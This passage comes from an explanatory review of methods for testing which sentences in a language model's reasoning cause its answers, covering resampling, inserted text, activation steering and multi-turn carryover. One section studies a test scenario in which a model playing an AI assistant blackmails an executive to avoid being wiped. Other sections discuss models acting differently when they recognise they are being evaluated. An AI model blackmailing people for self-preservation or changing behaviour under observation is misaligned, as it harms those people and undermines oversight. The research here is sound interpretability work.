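An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. If the answers change after a sentence, that sentence seems to matter. This method can miss important sentences when the solution depends on a step that the model always takes near the end. Every forced answer before that step will be wrong, so the sentence that planned the solution will seem to have contributed nothing.

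Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its solution instead. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ, they generated 100 continuations starting just after it and 100 starting just before it. In the second set, the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ.

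Some of the new sentences mean the same as the original, which would hide its effect. The researchers leave these out, using a program that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. They then calculate

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(answer | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over the possible answers. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

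One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Suppose the model has written "20" and then adds, "Let me check this by converting to decimal." The counts in this table are invented.

| Next sentence | Continuations | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
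|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New, with a similar meaning | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| New, with a different meaning | 60 | 24 | 36 |

The model answers correctly 80% of the time with the original sentence and 40% of the time with a different one. The importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. If the experimenter had kept the 40 similar sentences, the second rate would have been 56% and the importance only 0.15. The importance is never negative, so the percentages are needed to tell that the sentence helped rather than hurt.

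Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations had ranked highest when influence was measured by forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning. A calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so the model usually repeats it if the experimenter deletes it.

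The choice of branching point also matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, sometimes in a single step, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning once the model had settled shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Branches that start after the model has settled will make every sentence look unimportant, so Bogdan and colleagues ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

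### When a deleted idea comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used branching to study why models blackmail someone in a well-known test scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. It learns that an executive called Kyle is going to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. In some runs, it threatens to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Its reasoning may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive.

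The researchers took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

All types of sentence mattered about equally by the measure from *Thought Anchors*. But that measure checks only whether the idea is missing from the next sentence. The prompt still describes the wipe, so if the experimenter deletes "I must prevent this", the model may write something similar a few lines later. Both sets of continuations then contain the idea, so comparing them shows little about its effect.

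A model may restate an idea after the sentence expressing it is deleted, so researchers measure how long the idea survives. They delete the sentence, generate a new continuation and find the sentence in it that is closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, they cut the text there and generate again. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until the idea no longer returns. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

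Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance was also tiny, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. When a decision is nearly evenly split, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a change of about three percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle a threat, mattered more.

Every text had ended in blackmail, which is a reason for caution about the low self-preservation score. With 100 continuations on each side and an evenly split outcome, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.01. Scores well below that may mean that the outcome was already nearly certain at most of these points, so no sentence could change it much. The labelling doesn't explain the low score, because plans that stressed survival counted as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's importance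 if plans matter.

The result also covers only the sentences in the model's reasoning, and a motive may affect the model without appearing in them. A model that never writes about survival has still read that it will be wiped in seven minutes. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. Testing the motive would require a different prompt, such as one in which nobody plans to wipe the model.

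The higher score for planning may also mislead because a text that never mentions a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the deleted sentence did. Suppose half of all continuations end in blackmail whether or not the model states the plan at this point. In 100 continuations, the plan appears later in 45 of the 50 that end in blackmail and in five of the 50 that don't, where the model mentions it and drops it. If the experimenter keeps only the continuations without the plan, five of the remaining 50 end in blackmail. The rate appears to fall from 50% to 10%, an importance of 0.37, although deleting the sentence had no effect on the rate.

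When the plan returns, the resilience procedure cuts the text at that point and generates again. This is better than discarding the whole continuation because it keeps runs that were heading for blackmail. But it measures the effect of keeping the plan out of the entire text, which is a much bigger change than deleting one sentence. The bias also comes back if the experimenter drops runs in which the plan keeps returning.

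### Sentences the model could have written

An experimenter can also insert a sentence instead of deleting one. Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To get on-policy expressions of doubt, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked those that expressed doubt. They wrote off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or a different run of the same model.

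The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail by raising doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives. The off-policy sentences barely changed the final rate of blackmail, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen points.

The researchers also checked whether the text just after the insertion ignored it or changed course:

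| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: changed course | Maths: ignored | Maths: changed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the next step almost as often as a resampled one, but it rarely changed the decision, presumably because the model later returned to its earlier line of reasoning. In maths, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, so resampling doesn't always have the advantage.

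If the preceding text is the same, "But I'm not sure" leads to the same probabilities whether the model or the experimenter wrote it. The larger effect of resampled sentences compared with handwritten ones must therefore come from the words, or from where the researchers inserted them. In one of their examples, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a plain fact from an email, that only Kyle can start the wipe. In another, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows the model's suggestion that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Both sentences express doubt, but only the resampled one gives a reason to abandon a particular idea. Resampled sentences may therefore have a larger effect partly because they are more relevant to the text before them.

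Handwritten text can also have a very large effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, justified either by hatred of humans or by a milder reason.

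| Model | Item appears normally | After the hateful reason | After the milder reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

These insertions specify exactly what the answer should leave out, whereas "But I'm not sure" doesn't specify any change. The models also rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning when asked why the item was missing. After the hateful reason was inserted, they mentioned it in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, so asking a model about its reasoning can't replace a rerun.

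A large effect from inserted text doesn't show that the model normally needs its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four sets of yes/no questions. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so the models could usually answer the same way without it. But on questions about anachronisms, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers.

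Even a paraphrase can change how a model continues its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning of nine models, and generated eight continuations after each. The edits included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a false mathematical fact. The models usually still reached the right answer, though meaningless or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy. The paraphrases had removed expressions such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models find their mistakes. A paraphrase used as a control, as in Yang and colleagues' medical experiments, should therefore keep these expressions.

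### Moving reasoning to another prompt

A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer even when the reasoning never mentions it. To find out where the hint has its effect, Macar and colleagues moved reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions 100 times each, with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the suggested answer was wrong. On 40 questions, the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked one text that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

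Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written when the question included a hint, and attached its first sentence to the same question without the hint. They generated 100 continuations from that point, then repeated the process with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model did not immediately reject the biased reasoning, although it could no longer see the hint. Macar and colleagues call such reasoning "nudged" because they think the hint slightly affects many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

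Some of that rise was inevitable. Suppose the model chooses B in 20% of runs without a hint. If the experimenter continues only the texts from those runs, starting from later and later points, the share of B will rise from 20% to near 100%, because the final sentences practically state the answer. It would be useful to compare the hinted texts with unhinted texts that end in the same wrong answer. If both curves rise in the same way, we can infer little about hints from the gradual shape.

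Another finding avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on picking texts by their answer. Across all the reasoning texts collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to stop and reconsider.

The same design can measure how much of the hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let Y(prompt, reasoning) be the share of hinted answers for a given combination. That part of the effect is

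Y(plain, hinted reasoning) − Y(plain, plain reasoning).

To estimate it, the experimenter needs a random sample of the reasoning written under each prompt, including texts in which the hint failed. The experimenter must also cut off the final answer, or the result will only show that models can copy a conclusion.

### What a branch shows about the original run

A set of branches gives the probabilities of different outcomes from a chosen point. It doesn't show what one particular run would have done if a sentence had been removed. Finding that out would require replaying the run's original sampling noise.

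Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one sentence from a chain of thought, leave everything after it in place, and calculate how much less likely the later sentences become. This takes far less computation than generating 100 continuations per sentence because the model doesn't have to generate any new text. It measures how strongly the later text depends on the missing sentence, but doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

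An experimenter can study a model's general habits by using many texts with few branches from each. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 texts for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, made one branch from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a no but had hardly any effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of yes answers by up to 7.5 percentage points.

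The smaller effects in this study may be noise. The sentence "The candidate is John Smith" contains almost no information, but it appeared to lower the share of yes answers by 2.6 points for one résumé and raise it by 1.5 points for another. A difference of two or three points for a more informative sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence affected the answers.

Another difficulty is that sentences picked for their meaning may also share other properties. This has happened in research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that treats a request as a test of the model's ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of its limits. On a set of safety-related requests, Qwen3-32B complied between 24 and 46 percentage points more often when it wrote the first kind. An experimenter who inserts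 or removes evaluation-aware sentences without separating the two kinds could get very different results depending on the mix.

This may help explain why studies disagree. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) that such statements had little effect on open-weight models' behaviour, both in on-policy comparisons and when the text was inserted. Aranguri and Bloom found that the statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. These studies also used different models and tests, so the mix of statements is only one possible reason.

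Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning may also leave its recognition of the test in place. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until a detector found no mention of testing. Type hints were still more common in test-like tasks, by 7.0 percentage points in their main model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. The prompt still contained the signs of a test, and the model could respond to them without writing about them.

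Reports of resampling experiments should include examples of the replacement sentences as well as their average effect, so readers can see whether the replacements differ from the originals in confidence, detail or proposed action. Comparing several kinds of replacement also helps. If every kind reduces blackmail, the reduction probably comes from losing the original sentence, but if only ethical objections reduce it, their content matters.

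### Changing activations instead of text

An experimenter with an open-weight model can also change the activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer while processing a token, without changing the text. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations just before the reasoning began and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and questions it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction, *w*. On most tasks, the position of a question's activations along *w* predicted the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

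To test whether the direction influences the answer, they added a multiple of it to the activations *x* at every token the model then wrote:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. The push often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed too. In one example, the model was asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and reached the wrong answer.

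Adding a large vector in any direction can disrupt a model and make it guess. As a control, the researchers added a random vector of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it. This also changed some answers, but fewer than *w* did. The control serves the same purpose as a paraphrase that changes as many words as the edit. In a reasoning model, both vectors changed few answers, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

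An edited text is something the model could read in ordinary use, but a changed activation may be a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the normal values of two activations fill a circle with a radius of 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper found that three common methods of changing activations all moved them outside their usual range.

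This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. It is misleading if the unusual values activate a part of the network that plays no role in normal use but happens to produce the expected answer, because the experiment then seems to confirm a wrong explanation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the related point that changing the answer does not show that the experimenter changed the quantity the model normally uses to reach it.

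Researchers can check whether changed activations fall outside the range found in ordinary runs. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the changed activations in Gemma 3 stayed within that range. Equally large disturbances at the next token had a very different effect, so general disruption could not explain the result. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to on-policy text, a method that moves activations only through values like those the model normally produces, instead of along a straight line.

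Bogdan and colleagues used an intervention that lies between the two. They left a sentence in the context but blocked later tokens from drawing on it through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, and measured how the later tokens' probabilities changed. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is natural because blocking attention measures one sentence's direct effect on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

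Once a model has written text while its activations were being changed, removing the change doesn't return the model to its starting state. For example, if adding a direction to the activations led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, that false claim stays in the context and can affect everything the model writes afterward. To separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the text, an experimenter can stop adding the direction after a few sentences, then generate branches with and without the text written under it.

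## How earlier turns change later answers

When a model answers two questions in one conversation, it reads the first question and its own first answer before it produces its second answer. For example, if the model says yes to "Is chess a sport?", that exchange is still in the context when it answers "Is chess physically demanding?" This violates Holland's assumption of causal transience and reintroduces carryover.

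An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates how much a model's later answers depend on what is written in the context. A model read ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the researchers later asked for its choice, its answers were spread across the ten options. When the context stated a particular secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the probability. The text up to the end of the instruction was identical in every rerun, so any hidden choice the model made while reading it would have been the same each time, and the later answers would have agreed. The model therefore apparently made no hidden choice, though a different instruction might still produce one.

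### Separating the question, the answer and the length

The chess exchange could affect the later answer because the model has seen the first question, because it has given a particular answer, or because the context is longer. Four runs of the second question can separate these effects. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Before "Is chess physically demanding?" | Log-odds of yes | Probability of yes |
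|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 50% |
| A neutral exchange of the same length | −0.1 | 48% |
| "Is chess a sport?", answered yes | 0.8 | 69% |
| "Is chess a sport?", answered no | −0.2 | 45% |

The neutral exchange lowers the log-odds by 0.1, which is the effect of having any earlier text of that length. Changing the first answer from no to yes raises the log-odds by 1.0. Averaging the last two rows balances out the two answers and gives 0.3. This is 0.4 higher than after the neutral exchange, and the difference is the effect of having seen the question.

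In an ordinary conversation, the two possible answers to the first question are rarely equally likely. If the model says in 90% of conversations that chess is a sport, it will answer yes to the second question in 0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 45% = 67% of them. Asking the first question therefore raises the share of yes answers to the second from 48% to 67%, mostly because the model usually answers yes to the first.

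The neutral exchange needs some thought, because irrelevant text can also change an answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), short irrelevant passages lowered the logit of the correct answer. The effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens.

### Length and competing text

Long contexts often make models less accurate, but the content of the added text may matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small models for the code. When random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence filled the rest of the text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. In texts of about 2,000 tokens, adding just one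 different code for the river typically made the right one about four times less likely.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or hid it from the model's attention, and performance still fell in many cases. Liu argues that these controls themselves lower performance. Hiding the filler reduced accuracy on the secret codes by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not reduce accuracy when the model could read it. On general exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while readable filler reduced it only to 57.5%.

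Readable, unrelated text is therefore a better control than blank or hidden text. Length may still matter for harder reasoning, since Liu tested long readable filler only on a task that involved finding a code. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gives some further evidence that length alone has little effect. When models processed many items in one prompt, their success rate stayed about the same after each item was padded from about 136 tokens to 326.

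### Changing one word of the first answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect of the earlier answer in 22 open-weight models with between half a billion and 73 billion weights. The questions were about 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, such as lawyers and nurses. Each category had six yes/no questions. For activities, they included "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess a game?" and "Is chess dangerous?" Asking every pair of questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per entity, or 3,600 in total.

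The instructions told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, using only the word Yes or No. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's turn, once as Yes and once as No, and calculated the log-odds of a yes to the second question from the model's token probabilities. The measure is

shift = log-odds(second yes, after Yes) − log-odds(second yes, after No).

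A check confirmed that the two contexts in every pair differed in exactly one token. The first question and the length were the same in both, so the whole shift must come from the first answer.

A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 98.2% only to 99.3%. Most of the answers had probabilities near such an extreme. In the 19 models trained to follow requests (instruction training), about two-thirds of second answers had a probability of at least 99% when the model was given the question alone.

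Even so, in 21 of the models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second yes up or down by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the remaining model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, it moved by 71 points.

A first yes made a second yes less likely for most pairs in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but more likely for most pairs in the three base models, which have had no instruction training. The decrease is sometimes just a matter of consistency, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has less reason to call it a vegetable. An experimenter can't correct for carryover by assuming that models tend to repeat themselves.

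### How the first answer has its effect

Armstrong also looked for the effect in the models' activations. For each question, the difference between the activations at the answer token after Yes and after No gives a direction, much like the one Cox and colleagues computed from a model's yes-or-no answers. When two questions had similar directions, answering yes to one tended to shift the answer to the other towards yes. The rank correlation between similarity and shift was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model.

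Averaging the directions over many questions gives one direction shared by all the topics. Armstrong removed this direction by setting the activations' position along it to the average for ordinary text, at every token and across a range of layers. At most 17% of the shift remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75%. A yes about chess and a yes about tofu therefore affect later answers largely through the same internal signal.

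Removing the signal also changed some answers to questions asked alone, so the signal isn't only a record of the previous answer. In the mildest version of the edit, which left the first token of the context untouched, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept the same answer on at least 90% of these questions, but Qwen3-1.7B did so on only 60%. The signal seems to include part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

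Models differ more in how later tokens use the signal. In the smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads could account for the whole shift. In the models with 70 billion weights or more, the top ten accounted for between 28% and 40% of it.

In one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direction of the effect depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. A first yes made a second yes more likely in only 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey participant, but in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. Under the assistant prompt, the ten heads that had mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the second answer the opposite way from the overall effect. In the five other models that Armstrong tested with both prompts, the corresponding heads still pushed the same way as the overall effect. A correction for carryover estimated with one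 system prompt could therefore make the results worse with another.

Armstrong forced every first answer, including some that the model would almost never have given. If a model says that chess is a game 99% of the time, the shift after a forced No applies to one conversation in a hundred. The shift is still measured correctly, but such off-policy answers count as much in the averages as the usual ones. The answers were also single words. A model that explains its first answer adds many more tokens to the context, and these may have their own effects.

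### Opinions after debating and reading

Longer exchanges can change opinions much more. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them a task that filled the context with text, and then asked again. In one task, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of whether to comply with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with factual information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions.

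In a different task, models read works by political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words at a time, and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own web research instead, GPT-5 changed only 1.7%.

Some answers would have changed even without the extra text. The 1.7% suggests this noise was small for GPT-5 on the political questions. It may have been larger in the debates, because the researchers chose risky requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. Answers to such borderline requests may flip more easily, and an A/A test would measure how often they change without the extra text. The reading results are more convincing because stated opinions moved towards the politics of the text, whereas noise would have moved them in both directions.

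It's less clear which part of the text changed the answers. Geng and colleagues picked three conservative texts and ten survey topics, and Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading. When they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, it still changed 90%. They conclude that a text's general slant matters more than what it says about the topic. But Grok 4 also changed 77% of its answers when it read only the ten closest sentences, so the slant alone may be enough, and so may a few relevant sentences. Each percentage comes from only about 30 answers.

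The effect of adding more text also varied. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the researchers increased the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive texts it usually appeared early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive on most questions, so they had less room to move in that direction.

### Instructions spread over several turns

Carryover also affects how well models do a task. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one example, the model must work out how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.

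Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several turns. When all the pieces arrived in one message, scores were 95% of the original, so the rewording needed to split the instructions explains little of the drop. The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it.

Part of the drop could come from having to collect facts from several messages. Laban and Hayashi tested this on four of the tasks by adding a final message that repeated all the pieces:

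| Model | All the pieces in one message | One piece at a time | One at a time, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The final message contains all the necessary information, just as the single message does, so the remaining gaps of 14 and 18 points are due to the earlier conversation.

Results also varied more from run to run. The gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, while its best attempts became only 16% worse. Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points. An experimenter therefore needs more runs to measure an effect in a long conversation than in a single reply.

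Newer models still have the problem, though it may be less severe. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own replies were the cause. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software and fell by 13 on programming tasks. Earlier replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes.

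Replacing the replies also shortened the context. For 264 of the conversations, the researchers tried a second placeholder that repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The short placeholder raised scores by 6.9 points and the long one by 6.8, so the improvement came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the context.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Of the conversations where the answer was either right or wrong, 48% had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. But they tried about six replacements in each conversation, so some were likely to succeed by chance. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, 17 did not give the same kind of result in all three runs. Replaying the failed conversations unchanged would show how many recover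 anyway.

In all these replays, the user's messages stay the same regardless of the model's replies, although a real user would probably have complained after receiving "Acknowledged" five times in a row.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found similar carryover in real chats. In one, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code that caused a bug in the new version. Without the earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. Across the chats they studied, 36% of follow-up messages could be answered without any earlier text.

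### Distance from the instructions

Earlier turns can also make answers worse by separating the instructions from the question. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) gave six models 198 difficult four-option science questions after up to 64,000 tokens of either ordinary chat or exam questions with answers. The table gives accuracy with no earlier text and after 64,000 tokens. Its exam questions are on non-scientific subjects such as history and law.

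| Model | No earlier text | After chat | After exam questions, instructions only at the start | After exam questions, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 35.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

Repeating the instructions just before the final question restored most of the lost accuracy. Gemini Flash scored 12.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a loss of scientific knowledge can't explain its score. It had probably stopped giving its answers in the required format.

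The instructions always came after the ordinary chat and just before the question, so their distance from the question can't explain the drop of six or seven points in GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Other models wrote the replies in those chats, which may have made the context less natural for the model continuing it.

### Are these effects like learning and fatigue?

Learning and fatigue change a person, and those changes last after the task ends. For a model, discarding the context removes every effect of the earlier turns at once, and giving a new run the same transcript restores them all, even though that run did none of the earlier work.

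"Learning" is a reasonable word when the earlier text contains something useful, such as a correct answer or a fact the model lacked. But the experiments by Hankache and colleagues showed little sign of a practice effect. After 64,000 tokens of science questions and answers, with the instructions repeated, none of the six models improved by more than one percentage point on the harder questions, and some got worse.

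Several researchers describe a decline over long outputs as fatigue. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) defines it as a progressive decline, within a single run, in how closely the model follows its instructions and how reliable its predictions are. One warning sign is a drop in the model's attention to the prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured how long GPT-4o mini could keep making the word replacements required by its instructions. The model got 95% of them right over about 3,300 words of an answer, and the fitted curve suggests that this would fall to 50% after about 12,000 words. In *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), AI agents' replies became shorter during uninterrupted runs of up to six hours, although the later stages of a project may simply need shorter replies.

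Fatigue is a misleading explanation for this decline. A break doesn't help a model, because its context is the same an hour later. Repeating the instructions can help a great deal, though it wouldn't make a person less tired. The decline also isn't always gradual. GPT-4o lost seven points after the first 4,000 tokens of chat and had lost no more by 64,000.

Training can also remove much of the loss in split conversations, which suggests that the loss is partly a habit. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for missing details and then answer as they would have answered the complete instruction, which largely closed the gap in its tests. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants, and reduces it by having a second model rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions.

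An experimenter can test whether fatigue explains worse answers late in a long conversation by giving the text of that conversation to a new run and asking the next question there. If the new run does just as badly, the text is enough to cause the decline. Replacing parts of the text with unrelated text of the same length can then show which parts matter.

Removing only some of the text may leave carryover. Some programs shorten long conversations by replacing earlier turns with a summary. If the summary mentions that the model called chess a sport, that answer can still influence the next one.

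## Measuring question-order effects

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. For Clinton, 50% of people said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in people's first answers but only three points in their second answers.

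The order effect on a question is the percentage of yes answers when it comes second minus the percentage when it comes first. The effect was +7 points for Clinton and −8 for Gore. Each person heard only one order, so the poll can't show which people would have answered differently in the other order.

Order effects have more than one cause. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020), which retested two well-known examples on 25,640 people in 12 countries, attributes one to a norm of even-handedness and the other to subtraction or perceptual contrast. Researchers can't identify the cause from the size of a shift alone, so some also examine how answers to the two questions are related.

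### How often the two answers differ

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, break down the answers of the 879 people in the Gallup poll who said yes or no to both questions:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
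| Different answers (middle two rows, before rounding) | 22.1% | 22.5% |

When Gore came first, more people said yes to both questions and fewer said no to both. But the share who gave different answers hardly changed. For any two yes/no questions A and B, the statistic that measures this is

q = P(different answers, A first) − P(different answers, B first).

The QQ ("quantum question") equality is the prediction that q is zero. It allows large order effects on each question, as long as the two answers differ equally often in both orders. In the Gallup poll, q was −0.003.

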